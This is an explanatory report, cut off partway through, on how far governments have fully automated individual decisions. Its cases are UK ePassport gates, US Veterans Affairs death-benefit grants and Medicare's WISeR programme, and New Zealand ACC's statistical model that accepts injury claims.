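# Has any government agency fully automated a decision? Where AI assists officials and where it replaces them

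## What counts as a fully automated decision

Automated decision-making in government means using software to do some or all of the work of deciding an individual case, such as whether a person gets a grant, owes a tax, may enter a country or has to pay back a benefit. The software may be a short list of conditions a programmer copied from a statute, or a statistical model that estimates how likely a claimant is to be cheating. Its role also varies. In *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?*, Paul Miller, writing as Ombudsman of New South Wales (the official who investigates complaints against that Australian state's agencies), distinguishes tools that assist human decision-makers, tools that augment them and tools that replace them.

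Well-informed people could truthfully give opposite answers about whether AI has replaced officials, because they mean different things by "decision", "fully" and often "AI". A tax official could say it has, pointing to assessments that were sent out without anyone looking at them. A minister could say it hasn't, because officials remain responsible for everything the department does.

A decision can mean the outcome a person receives or any finding made in reaching it. If software establishes that an applicant passes the income test for a benefit and staff decide everything else, the agency has automated a partial determination, a finding on one legal condition of the case. Some people would call that an automated decision and others would not.

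A decision is best described as fully automated when it takes effect without any official having first considered that case. It still counts as fully automated if an official later hears an appeal, as usually happens. People also write the law, buy the software and set its thresholds, but if all of this counted as human involvement, the term would be useless, because no government has ever automated a decision that completely and none ever will.

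Some people use "AI" for any software that takes over a clerk's task, while others reserve it for learned models, whose weights or rules a statistical or machine-learning method derived from past data. A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. For example, it might pay applicants who are under 25 and whose household earns less than a stated sum. Miller notes that only some of the technology in his own case studies would count as AI, and he thinks that what a technology does matters more to administrative law than what it is. That seems right for somebody who has just lost a benefit, but the distinction between rule-based systems and learned models is still useful in practice. When a rule-based system refuses someone, an official can trace the refusal to a condition and compare that condition with the statute. A learned model may have no such condition, only a score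 built from many weights.

Several arrangements fall between software that helps officials and software that replaces them, and they look alike from outside. In decision support, the software sorts, scores, summarises or recommends, but an official makes the decision and is free to depart from the software's output. This is usually called keeping a human "in the loop". *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) cites a US state supreme court that in 2016 accepted a judge's use of an algorithmic rating in sentencing because the rating had not been the determinative factor.

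When the software's output is binding, officials must adopt it even if they think it is wrong. The decision is not fully automated, because somebody has considered the case, but that person cannot change the result. An official may also have an override, the power to replace the result before it takes effect, and never use it. Review counts as meaningful human involvement only when the reviewer has the authority, information and time to change the outcome. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different conclusion, can reduce the reviewer's role to a formality even if the rules stay the same.

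### The steps of a decision

Most decisions about individuals go through the same steps. An agency gathers facts, determines whether they meet each legal condition, chooses the outcome, notifies the person, and hears any challenge. Software can take over any of these steps while officials do the rest.

If a government offers a grant to students from poorer families, a computer can fetch the parents' income from tax records and the student's enrolment from the university, so no clerk has to collect them. Learned models also gather facts. French tax authorities use image recognition to find possible undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs, and the tax office handles the steps that follow.

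Some conditions, such as whether the family's income falls under the ceiling, need only arithmetic. Whether a student has broken with her parents for good, so that their income should not count, is a judgement on which two sensible officials might disagree. The agency can leave the income test to the computer and send the estrangement question to a person. How much the person then contributes depends on the mix of cases. If income alone settles nearly every application, the computer has in substance decided nearly all of them, even if an official signs the letters.

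Choosing the outcome is mechanical where the statute fixes the amount of the grant, but not where officials have discretion, meaning the law lets them choose between outcomes according to the circumstances. For example, an office may be allowed to waive repayment of an overpaid grant because of hardship. Notice is easy to automate, but it is also easy to send a letter that states the result without the condition that determined it, which doesn't tell the student what to dispute. An agency could even automate its review of challenges, although a review that applies the same conditions to the same data will return the same answer.

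An office can complete every step before a challenge without staff when the facts are in official registers and the conditions need no judgement. Governments did this long before anyone called it AI. In Germany, section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code has expressly allowed tax offices to make assessments entirely by computer since 2017, as long as nothing in the case gives a reason for an official to handle it. The Netherlands automated student grants earlier. In 2002, the political scientists Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis used those grants as an example of an administration in which the important choices are made when programmers design the software, and no longer when a worker handles a case. Miller also thinks the simpler tools are not new, but that their power, complexity, scale and prevalence have changed.

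Older forms of automation can still go wrong. In Denmark, people had to have worked 225 hours in the previous year to receive full welfare benefits, and a private consultancy built a tool to apply this simple condition automatically. According to *The algorithmic administration*, an explainer from the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, a software error then cut many people's benefits. Municipalities had to check every case by hand, which took between thirty minutes and three hours per case. Miller expects mistakes in translating law into code to remain the most common source of unlawful conduct in this field. A coding error affects every case it applies to, and individual claimants are poorly placed to notice it.

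Government agencies routinely make fully automated decisions under written rules. The current dispute is about learned models, whose criteria no legislator wrote down, and decisions that call for judgement.

### Questions to put to each case

A single label, "automated" or "not automated", hides most of what one would want to know about a programme. Five questions bring it out.

1. Did the software's criteria come from data, or did people write them? Many systems combine the two, and then one has to ask which part settled the result.
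2. Could an official change the result before it took effect? A power that exists on paper counts for less than one that somebody has the time and information to use.
3. Could the system only approve, or could it also refuse? A favourable decision gives a person what she asked for. An adverse one refuses, reduces, cancels or penalises.
4. Did the software settle the whole case, or make a partial determination?
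5. What review followed, who had to ask for it, and did a person carry it out?

The answers vary independently, so knowing only that a human is involved is not very informative. A hand-written rule that cancels benefits when a clerk presses a button can do far more damage than a learned model that approves small claims unattended. Wrongly refusing benefits may leave someone unable to pay rent, while a wrong approval usually costs the public some money.

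### An everyday example: the passport gate

The United Kingdom has had ePassport gates at its airports since 2008. The government's announcement *8 and 9-year-olds now eligible to use eGates* (2026) put the number of gates at more than 290. An opposition speaker told a House of Commons committee in June 2026 that the gates process most arrivals at the busiest ports (Hansard, *Draft Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) (Amendment) Order 2026*, 2026).

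David Neal, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, described how the gates work in *An inspection of ePassport gates* (2022). The traveller presents a passport, and the gate reads the printed page and the chip. It runs security checks on the document and the person, compares a live photograph with the image on the chip, tests whether someone is trying to trick the camera, and searches government watchlists. If all the checks pass, the doors open.

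The legal effect of the gate opening depends on the traveller. British and Irish citizens need no permission to enter, so the gate only confirms their nationality. A person with a visa or settled status already has permission. But under article 8B of *The Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) Order 2000*, a visitor from an eligible country, such as Japan or the United States, may obtain permission, known as leave to enter, "by passing through an automated gate". The leave lasts six months and does not allow employment or recourse to public funds. The visitor receives no stamp or written notice, according to the government's *e-Passport Gate Guidance*. Border Force, the agency that staffs the border, keeps the record on its system.

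Under a 2010 amendment, an immigration officer could authorise a person in advance to enter through an automated gate under a particular category, such as business visitor, and the person then received leave automatically on passing through. Article 8B, which dates from 2019, requires no such authorisation. The explanatory note to the 2026 amendment, which the UK Parliament published, describes visitors as obtaining leave "with no authorisation by an immigration officer". The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) (Amendment) Order* (2026) similarly contrasts the automatic immigration and security checks at the gates with manual controls.

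Checking whether a person belongs to a class defined by law seems to be a decision even when a gate does it. One could object that nobody is deciding anything, because lawmakers have already admitted a class of people and the gate only checks who belongs to it. But a great many administrative decisions consist of this kind of check, and an officer who did the same check at a desk would be making a decision.

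The gate uses both written and learned criteria. It checks age, nationality and the watchlist by comparing data with written conditions. To compare faces, it uses facial recognition software, a learned model that developers train on large numbers of photographs instead of writing rules for when two pictures show the same person. People set the threshold for how close a likeness must be to count as a match. During the pandemic, Neal recorded reports that gates had admitted travellers in face masks, and he noted that newer algorithms can reach the threshold using only the area around the eyes. The Home Office told him it had found nobody admitted in error. The learned model only checks whether the traveller is the passport's holder, and no model predicts from past data which visitors will obey the law.

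An official can change the result, because a monitoring officer can reject a traveller from the gate. The officer watches live camera footage of up to ten gates, makes sure that one person enters at a time, follows up watchlist matches and logs faults. The limit was five gates until 2017, when Border Force raised it after an evaluation aimed at automating much of the officer's decision-making. Neal found that at ports with five gates or fewer, an on-screen message prompted the officer to authorise each child to continue. A person therefore decided about each child at those ports, while adults went through unless someone stepped in.

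The Home Office describes the monitoring role as more substantial than this. According to its operating procedures, the officer is not a mere "machine minder" (Neal 2024, *A re-inspection of ePassport gates*) and has the same responsibilities for safeguarding and counter-terrorism as a colleague at a desk. The minister in charge of the 2026 change told the Commons committee that officers would continue to monitor the gates and intervene where necessary (Hansard). But one officer told Neal's inspectors that there was not a lot to do other than look at the screen. Official guidance recommends monitoring for no more than thirty minutes at a stretch and sets a limit of one hour, but at Stansted in May 2023 Neal's team watched officers do an hour and three quarters. Even a fresh and attentive officer has only camera footage and alerts to go on, and does not routinely question adult travellers.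 The officer can stop a visitor but has no duty to consider each one before the doors open, so for an adult visitor, leave to enter at the gate meets the definition of a fully automated decision.

A gate can admit people but cannot refuse them entry to the country, so every refusal still involves an official. When the doors stay shut, the traveller goes to a referrals officer at a staffed desk. The officer's instructions are to assume that the person may be an impostor, to bear in mind that up to 75% of rejections come from a failed face comparison, and to make whatever further checks the case needs.

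After the gates opened to visitors from seven more countries in 2019, a draft Home Office evaluation listed a drop in refusals of those nationals among the consequences. This is possibly because the gates can only approve entry, so they let in a few people whom an officer would have refused, but the Home Office had not yet established the causes when Neal reported. The gates also rejected some people who were entitled to use them, although such a rejection is not a refusal of entry in law. At Luton and Stansted, Neal found that the gates kept sending some EU citizens with settled status to the desk because Home Office systems still held records of their earlier, unsuccessful applications. At Luton, officers had to question each of these passengers and often detained them briefly while making enquiries.

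For a visitor, the gate makes the whole decision, partly because lawmakers narrowed what has to be decided. An officer at a desk can ask why a traveller has come and for how long. Article 8B still requires that the traveller be seeking entry as a visitor, but the gate compares documents, faces and records, which don't reveal a person's plans. Removing the routine interview did as much to make automation possible here as any advance in face recognition.

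Review is also uneven. A person sees rejected travellers within minutes but doesn't routinely check those who are admitted. Under the 2010 amendment, if anyone questioned whether a traveller had obtained leave at a gate under its terms, she had to show when and how she entered, which is difficult without a passport stamp.

### Why the line matters

When an official decides a case, the person who loses can ask for reasons, use them in an appeal, and expect somebody at the agency to answer for them. Automating the decision can weaken all three protections. A traveller rejected at a passport gate can ask a referrals officer, who sees a code for the rejection, but the official guidance *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* warns that national security may prevent Border Force from explaining it in detail. In France, according to AlgorithmWatch, a welfare case worker's only advice to people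 in difficulty was that nothing could be done because it was "the algorithm's fault"; the researcher Soizic Pénicaud and several organisations had to file freedom of information requests to learn how the algorithm worked. The case worker was probably wrong in law, because, as Miller points out, parliaments give statutory powers to legal persons and nobody can delegate those powers to a machine, so on paper the decision always belongs to someone. Coglianese and Lai argue that automation may even make administration more accountable, since a machine-learning system only works if people state its goal with mathematical precision. That precision helps a legislator who wants to know what a programme is trying to achieve, but it does much less for a claimant who wants to know why the agency turned her down and who there could change the decision.

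## United States federal agencies: the claim that people still decide

Cary Coglianese, the University of Pennsylvania law professor who thinks automation may help accountability, had earlier surveyed American government for fully automated decisions. In *AI in Adjudication And Administration*, Coglianese and Ben-Dor (2021) wrote that they had "yet to see fully automated decision-making" in either courts or agencies. Penn Today's *AI technology in courts and administrative agencies*, a university notice published before the article, quotes a fuller statement that no judicial or administrative body in the United States had introduced "total decision-making by algorithm", in which a digital system makes "a fully independent determination" without human judgment.

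The claim covers federal, state and local government, which is ambitious because thousands of American courts and agencies choose for themselves how to keep records and use them in decisions. Coglianese and Ben-Dor describe their work as a canvass of current uses, which is a sensible way to learn what agencies are doing but weak evidence that a practice exists nowhere. They found no machine learning in the courts, although judges setting bail, sentencing or granting parole did receive scores from risk tools that don't use it. Agencies did use machine learning to help deliver services, manage programmes and choose targets for enforcement.

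How much full automation people find also depends on how they define it. Coglianese and Lai distinguish software that gives an official an input, software that sets a default which stands unless an official overrides it, and software that makes the final decision, subject only to court review. They call only the last kind "human-out-of-the-loop." But a default can also take effect without anyone considering the case, if the official who could override it never opens the file. Counting only final decisions misses these cases and so understates full automation.

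Coglianese also wrote *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* (December 2020), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies make decisions. Most of the uses it describes leave the outcome to staff. He says it is "not difficult to imagine" systems that fully replace human judgment, which suggests that he did not know of one deciding people's cases. He did know of machine-learning systems that act alone on other tasks. Los Angeles uses one to turn its traffic lights red or green, and he calls it "effectively a robotic rulemaking system". The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses another to classify reports of workplace injuries. It assigns 81% of the codes and is more accurate, on average, than a trained human coder.

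In an essay, Coglianese (2021) wrote more cautiously that officials "still often" make the decisions behind the scenes. He thought an administration run on machine learning was perhaps only a few decades away.

Whether the 2021 claim was true depends on whether "algorithm" means any software or only a learned model. Coglianese and Ben-Dor were writing about artificial intelligence, so they probably meant learned models, and in that sense the claim may well have been true when they made it. It was already false for software in general, because Michigan had run a fraud system that penalised benefit claimants by computer, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had been granting some survivors' benefits entirely by computer since 2014.

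### The 2020 survey and the agencies' own lists

Coglianese based his account of federal practice on *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a survey commissioned by ACUS and led by David Freeman Engstrom, Daniel Ho, Catherine Sharkey and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. According to Stanford HAI (2020), the university's institute for human-centred AI, the team studied the use of AI at the top 142 federal agencies and then wrote detailed case studies. Engstrom told Federal News Network that ten computer science PhDs worked alongside the lawyers. The team found that 45% of the agencies it studied were experimenting with machine learning or had fully deployed it. Engstrom put the number of agencies studied at 120, but ACUS (2024) later reported 157 uses at 64 agencies, and 64 is 45% of 142, not of 120.

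Most of the uses that Coglianese summarises from the survey supported staff. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, algorithms flagged signs of insider trading and accounting fraud for enforcement staff, who handled the cases. The patent office used AI to search for earlier inventions so that examiners had more time for other parts of an application. The Social Security Administration used it to identify disability claimants who were likely to win, so that their appeals could move faster. An official still decides whether to award benefits, but the model affects how long people wait, and claimants it rates poorly have no obvious way of finding out.

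The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It predates ChatGPT, and ACUS notes that only two years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted more than 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. The team was also looking for machine learning, so the survey would have left out a program that paid benefits under written rules, however few people were involved.

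Agencies now publish inventories of their AI uses, and since April 2025, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget has required them to mark some entries as "high-impact". According to *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, an article on the federal technology news site FedScoop, a use is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect a person's rights or safety. The Biden administration used much the same test for its own labels. Some uses, such as medical devices and biometric identification, are presumed to qualify, but officials may decide that a particular tool does not, as long as they keep track of those decisions.

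If a tool is labeled high-impact, the agency must test it before deploying it, assess its effects, monitor it and train the people who use it. People harmed by a decision should get timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

In the 2025 inventories, FedScoop found that high-impact uses made up 59% of entries at VA, 36% at the Justice Department and 23% at Homeland Security. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed nearly 450 uses and labeled two of them high-impact, neither yet deployed. NASA labeled one of its 425 uses high-impact, and the Commerce Department left the category out.

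The test behind VA's 59% is how much weight an AI tool's output carries, so it covers a tool whose score an official nearly always follows as well as one that acts with no official present. The 59% is therefore not the share of VA's AI that decides cases alone. A high share may only mean that a department is candid or runs hospitals, and a low share is no more reassuring, because the agency that wants to use a tool also decides whether its output is a principal basis for a decision or action.

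Two HHS entries show how much discretion this leaves. The Office of Refugee Resettlement, which looks after children who arrive without their parents, uses a Palantir system to extract details about parents from the free-text notices that border officials send when they separate a family. HHS listed the system as safety-impacting in 2024. A year later, HHS reported that the system was presumed to be high-impact but wasn't, because it only extracts data and its output is not a principal basis for decisions.

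The same office receives hundreds of forms a day raising concerns about children it has released, and a backlog had built up because it had too few staff to read them. The 2024 inventory described an AI tool that would recommend which forms to deal with first. The 2025 entry has a different title and may describe a changed version of the tool. It mentions only extracting data and checking whether forms are complete. The department again decided that the tool was not high-impact.

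Both judgements could be correct. Extracting a parent's name from a notice is not a decision about the child, but an error there can delay the search for the parent. If the software ever ranks the forms, a warning in a low-ranked form may go unread for weeks without any official choosing to ignore it. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions. Settling how much people decide would require reading the files and counting how often officials departed from the software, which an inventory doesn't record.

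### Veterans Affairs: disability claims and death benefits

In July 2026, Robert Orifici, acting deputy chief information officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), told a House subcommittee that trained employees, not AI or automation, decide every disability claim, and that the tools support those decisions. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that about 600,000 claims were pending and that 80% of them were still at the evidence-gathering stage, where he said AI could help.

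The same article mentions an April report by VA's Inspector General, which found fault with about 8,000 automated decisions or letters. That report examined a different benefit from the one Orifici discussed, so it does not show that he misled Congress.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) concerns Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly tax-free payment to the surviving spouse, children or parents of a veteran whose death resulted from military service. The Pension and Fiduciary Service runs the program, although the benefit is not a pension in the ordinary sense.

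When a survivor applies, software scans the application and the death certificate, extracts data from them and applies predefined rules. If the claim passes every rule, the software writes the decision to grant the benefit, authorises the payment and produces the letter. If the claim fails at any stage, the software cannot refuse it and instead sends it to staff, who gather more evidence and decide it in the traditional way.

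Staff in the Pension and Fiduciary Service wrote the rules, and VA's technology office turned them into code. The part that reads scanned documents may contain a learned model, as text recognition usually does, but people set the conditions for payment. A claim that meets them all can go from application to letter with no human involvement, which makes this a fully automated decision covering the whole case.

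VA dates the practice earlier than the Inspector General does. In its reply to the review, it says it began automating grants end to end in 2014 under a separate provision, section 1318, which covers survivors of veterans who were rated totally disabled when they died. In November 2019, or May 2020 according to staff the Inspector General interviewed, VA extended automation to deaths caused by service. Both dates are before Coglianese and Ben-Dor's article was published.

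The Inspector General's team sampled 160 of about 8,100 eligible automated grants from the year to August 2024. In most of them the evidence supported the payment. The problems were mainly in the explanation. All 160 decisions failed the requirements for recording evidence, typically because they listed only the death certificate. In 145 cases the letter left out favourable findings, such as that the claimant was an eligible spouse. These omissions matter even to a claimant who has won, because the findings bind VA in later decisions, and a widow who doesn't know about them can't rely on them if the department reopens her case.

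Payment errors were rarer. The team found nine in its sample, which gives a central estimate of 418 among the 8,100 grants, or about 5%. Because it found so few, it reported only the lower bound of 190 decisions and $2.7 million in improper payments, including underpayments. WFDD (2026), a public radio station, describes one case in which a veteran had a service-connected disability of hypertension, or high blood pressure, and the death certificate gave the cause of death as pulmonary hypertension, a different condition. The system granted the claim as though the two were the same. A hurried clerk might also make this mistake, but an automated system could repeat it in every similar case.

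The Inspector General did not sample claims decided by staff, so the figures can't be used to judge whether people would have done better. Staff decisions certainly had some of the same faults. The manual then required a long explanation in each decision, and Pension and Fiduciary staff told the Inspector General's team that human claims processors also often wrote a short one. VA dropped the requirement for everyone in March 2025.

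VA's oversight of the system was weaker than its oversight of staff. An analyst reported in April 2020 that automated decisions listed only the death certificate, and VA closed the report the same month without changing anything. Later reviewers used a checklist to assess whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result, but not whether the letter met the law. VA agreed to revise the checklist but defended keeping it separate from the one for staff, arguing that staff checklists exist to catch human variation, which software doesn't have. That is true to a point, but checking for legal requirements is even more important when software consistently omits one.

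In the PACT Act of 2022, Congress listed principles for VA's automation, including that it "should not be end-to-end" and that staff should still make the decisions to grant benefits. A week before the Act became law, VA's lawyers had advised that "should" expressed an aspiration and would not stop the department from paying certain survivors automatically. They may be right about the wording, but the Inspector General found that VA did not tell Congress, in its modernisation plan or the later supplement, that some grants involved no human at all.

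The case for the system is speed. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that pending claims for this benefit fell from 29,299 in January 2025 to 9,349 in March 2026. Margarita Devlin, the senior VA official who gave Congress the figures, attributed the drop to how the department had directed its resources, and the figures don't show how much of it came from automation. Still, a correct payment with a poor letter is much better for a bereaved family than a long wait, and a system that only approves claims leaves the difficult ones to be handled as they would have been without it.

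Orifici's statement is compatible with the Inspector General's findings because his assurance holds only for disability claims. Software at VA still decides some claims alone. *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, a study of benefits decisions, notes that AI in government often does not look like a machine acting on its own and ranges from simple text recognition to more advanced assistance. VA's death benefits are at the most autonomous end of that range, but the rules for deciding them are simple enough that many people would not call them AI.

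### Medicare's WISeR programme

In January 2026, Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older people, began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a programme that uses AI on cases that may be refused. According to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece by the entrepreneur Reuben Steiger in The Contrarian, it operates in six states and screens certain services that doctors have ordered. The screening happens either before treatment, when the provider asks for approval (prior authorisation), or afterwards, before Medicare pays the bill.

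Private contractors do the screening for WISeR, and Steiger writes that Medicare pays them out of the savings from their denials. When the agency that runs Medicare announced the programme in 2025, it said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decisions. If they do, the technology supports the decision to refuse a request but does not fully automate it.

Steiger does not report how long clinicians spend on a file or how often they overrule a recommendation to refuse, so it is unclear how much their signature adds. A clinician who works for the contractor has the medical knowledge to disagree with the software, but the employer earns nothing when a request is approved. The contractor would have the same incentive to refuse without AI. AI makes it easier to produce a plausible reason for each refusal, and it may also affect how closely clinicians feel they need to look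 before signing.

He compares WISeR with an automated system in Texas that, according to legal aid lawyers, wrongly denied benefits to thousands of people. One father who had applied for food stamps and for Medicaid for his daughter kept calling but couldn't reach anyone able to explain the decision. The comparison is a fair warning about what happens when nobody can explain a refusal, but it isn't evidence that Medicare's reviewers behave the same way.

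### Whether there are enough people to decide

Agencies that promise officials will decide each case need enough officials to do so. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said at a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because government no longer had the resources. He proposed letting AI tools do the work and report back.

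FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* shows that Rojas was talking about IT. He said nothing about benefits, licences or penalties, although without that context his remark sounds like an admission that a department has stopped checking what its software decides about farmers or food stamps. He said AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks by themselves, should have minimal privileges and should run without a person only where the agency has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. Limiting an agent's access can stop it from damaging a network, but it doesn't help a person whose application the agent wrongly rejects while using only the access it was given.

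His reasoning can still apply to individual cases. Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that heard Orifici, made much the same observation about VA but drew the opposite conclusion. She said VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that letting "the computer do the work" could not make up for them. She added that the new tools often produce incorrect information, so that examiners feel like unpaid software testers, while VA punishes those who miss their production targets. Budzinski is a critic of the administration and gave no error rates, but a quota does put pressure on examiners to accept what the software has found, because questioning it takes longer.

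Staff cuts can therefore change who decides even if the rules stay the same. VA could lose another thousand examiners and still truthfully say that an employee decides every disability claim. But those employees would have less time to read each file, and the software's summary would have more influence on the result. The subcommittee's Republican chair, Tom Barrett, asked for policies that ensure a human is always deciding. Such a policy would need to limit how many cases one person may decide in a day.

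## New Zealand: injury claims accepted by a statistical model

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) had been using a statistical model to make fully automated decisions for more than two years by 2021, when Coglianese and Ben-Dor had yet to see such a decision in American government. ACC, which began in 1974 according to its *Statement of Intent 2026 2030* (2025), insures the country's residents and visitors against injury by accident, no matter who was at fault. In exchange for this cover, people give up the right to sue for compensatory damages, according to ACC's *Annual report 2025* (2025), and ACC receives more than two million claims a year.

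A doctor, physiotherapist or other health provider sends in the claim form, and ACC makes the cover decision, which is whether the Accident Compensation Act 2001 covers the injury. Other support, such as weekly payments for someone who cannot work, may need further decisions. ACC counted 1.8 million of the 2.1 million claims from 2016–17 as essentially one-off visits that needed nothing from it beyond the cover decision.

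Until 2018, staff processed every claim by hand. According to ACC's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018), about 69 people in Dunedin and Hamilton handled some 8,000 claims a day. A complete form took about thirty seconds for an injury outside work and two and a half minutes for a work injury. In that time the officer matched the claim to a client record, corrected the contact details, coded the accident and decided whether to grant cover. ACC accepted over 96% of claims, so the software mostly replaced quick approvals.

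### How a claim moves through the system

In September 2018, ACC introduced software, developed with Nicholson Consulting, that could accept a claim or refer it to staff but could not decline one. ACC (2018) had described the design in a technical summary the month before.

Written rules exclude some types of claim from automatic acceptance. If the form contains certain injury codes or words, the claim goes to a specialist team. ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2022), a release of internal documents, lists eight such types, including deaths, hearing loss, injuries caused by medical treatment, and "sensitive" claims, which mostly follow sexual abuse. Specialist claims make up about 5% of the total.

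A first model estimates how likely ACC is to accept each remaining claim. If the score reaches a threshold, the claim can be accepted. If the score is well below it, the claim goes to staff.

Claims that fall just short go to a second model, which ACC calls the complexity model. It estimates the cost of the claim from details such as the diagnosis, the time off work the doctor has specified and whether the patient has a job. If the estimate is low, the system accepts the claim anyway, because investigating it would not be worth the effort. Since this step is based on saving public money rather than on what the Act covers, it probably gives cover to a few people whom a strict official would have refused.

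A rules engine, which applies written conditions, then issues the result. It is needed partly because a form can list up to ten diagnoses, each with its own score. If any score falls below the threshold, the whole claim goes to staff. ACC gives the example of a patient with a sprained ankle and alcohol poisoning. The model would probably recommend accepting the sprain, but a person has to review the claim.

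The patient may then get a text message within seconds, while still with the doctor, according to a talk by one of the consultants reported in *Algorithm automates ACC's claims process* (McBeth, 2019). The consultant compared this with waiting weeks for a letter, but decisions on simple claims had taken only 14 hours on average, so most of that wait had other causes.

### How the model scores a claim

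The first model uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of something that either happens or doesn't. Each answer on the form has a weight, which is positive if it makes acceptance more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. The software looks up the weights in tables and adds them to a starting value. It then converts the total, z, into a probability, p:

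p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A total of zero gives a probability of 50%, and larger totals bring the probability closer to 100% without reaching it.

Diagnosis counts for more than all the other inputs combined, and each of more than 80,000 diagnosis codes has its own weight. The next five inputs matter about equally: the delay before the provider lodged the claim, where the accident happened, key terms in the description that have been associated with past refusals, how recently ACC declined a claim from the same person, and how often it has accepted claims from the same provider. Age matters least, and ACC left gender and ethnicity out of the model.

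The table below shows the calculation for three claims from a patient aged 34. All the weights and thresholds are invented. In this example, ACC accepts claims that score 99% or above, sends those between 95% and 99% to the complexity model, and refers the rest to staff.

| Invented weights | Sprained ankle, claim lodged after 2 days | Sprained ankle, lodged after 200 days, with a key term | Hernia, lodged after 2 days |
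|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Diagnosis | +3.2 | +3.2 | −3.0 |
| Delay | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Key term | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Age | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Provider's record | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Total (z) | 6.0 | 3.6 | −0.2 |
| Probability (p) | 99.8% | 97.3% | 45% |
| Result | Accepted | To the complexity model, which accepts it if it looks cheap | To staff |

The hernia claim goes to a person even though refusal is the more likely outcome under the model. ACC also set some of the real weights by hand. It gave any diagnosis it had seen fewer than 30 times, or accepted fewer than 20 times, a weight of −1234.5, which no combination of other answers can outweigh.

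ACC chose logistic regression because people can follow it. An official can see how much each answer raised or lowered the result. ACC also considered simple written rules, but thought they would become unmanageable with more than a couple of inputs. It considered what it called machine learning or artificial intelligence, such as neural networks, too, but expected it to be very hard to interpret and only slightly more accurate.

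One exception to this openness is a clinic's record with ACC. A patient with an ordinary sprain may have to wait for a member of staff partly because her clinic's record is poor, but the privacy assessment advised ACC always to consider refusing patients' requests for that record, because releasing it could harm the provider's business.

A sum that weighs each answer separately is also badly suited to judging whether the accident described could have caused the injury, because that depends on how two answers fit together. Most of the wrong acceptances that ACC later found were errors of this kind. Before launch, its reviewers had already found injuries that involved too little outside force to qualify, and had added "yawn" to the key terms.

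### What the model learned from

The developers derived the model's weights from 12 million anonymised claims made between 2010 and 2016. For each claim they used ACC's latest decision on cover instead of its first, so that the model would learn from the corrected outcome where ACC had changed its decision.

About 96% of those claims had succeeded, so a model that accepted every claim would be right 96% of the time without learning to distinguish the claims that were declined. The developers therefore oversampled declined claims, drawing on them more heavily to raise their share of the data from 4% to 15%. They built the model on 70% of the resulting data, used 20% to test and tune it, and kept 10% for a final assessment.

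Oversampling lowers the scores because it cuts the odds of acceptance in the training data from 24 to 1 (a 96 to 4 split) to less than 6 to 1 (85 to 15). Unless the developers corrected for this, a claim with a true 99% chance of acceptance would score only about 96%. This does little harm if ACC sets its threshold on the same scale, because the ranking of claims stays much the same, but a score of 96% may not mean a 96% chance of acceptance.

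Before launch, ACC tested various thresholds on a set of claims from late 2016. At a threshold of 99.43%, the model would have accepted 70% of eligible diagnoses, or 89,879, of which ACC had later declined 132. At 97.73%, it would have accepted 90%, or 115,558, of which ACC had later declined 409. Both error rates are below 0.4%, but ACC had declined 277 of the 25,679 additional diagnoses, or about 1.1%, seven times the rate in the first group. ACC attributed most of these refusals to information that nobody could have had at the time of the claim, such as a later change of diagnosis.

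ACC also hired the accounting firm Deloitte to test the model. Deloitte (2018) considered that ACC had resolved every issue it raised, but an issue could count as resolved if ACC decided it was immaterial and changed nothing.

### Why the software may approve but not refuse

The argument for letting only a person refuse a claim is that a wrong refusal could leave someone without treatment, while the software's possible mistakes are less serious. If it wrongly accepts a claim, ACC pays for something the Act doesn't cover, usually something cheap. If it wrongly refers a claim to a person, the patient waits longer for an answer, and ACC expected that delay to be a day or so. Canada applies a similar restriction to software that screens visa applications.

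Refusals are also harder to learn from past data. ACC had experts examine 329 claims that the model would have accepted but staff had declined. They set 200 aside because other checks should have caught them, for reasons such as a missing signature. Of the other 129, they thought staff had been right about 119 and wrong about ten. The sample included only disagreements, so it is weak evidence of how often staff were wrong overall. But a past refusal could mean that the injury wasn't covered, that somebody forgot to sign the form, or that an official made a mistake. A low score may reflect any of these, but a person who is turned down needs to know which condition of the Act she failed to meet.

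ACC's argument is weakest where it assumes that referring a claim to staff does no harm. Suppose that ACC still refuses four claims in every hundred, and that the software accepts ninety. Staff would then refuse four of every ten claims they see, up from four in every hundred. ACC sensibly doesn't show them the scores, because a probability of acceptance has no bearing on whether a particular claim deserves cover. But staff know that the software did not accept the claim, and it would be natural for them to start reading it with some suspicion.

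### The first year

ACC reviewed the system in October 2019 and later released the review. In its first year, the system automatically took 1.18 million claims from lodgement to acceptance.

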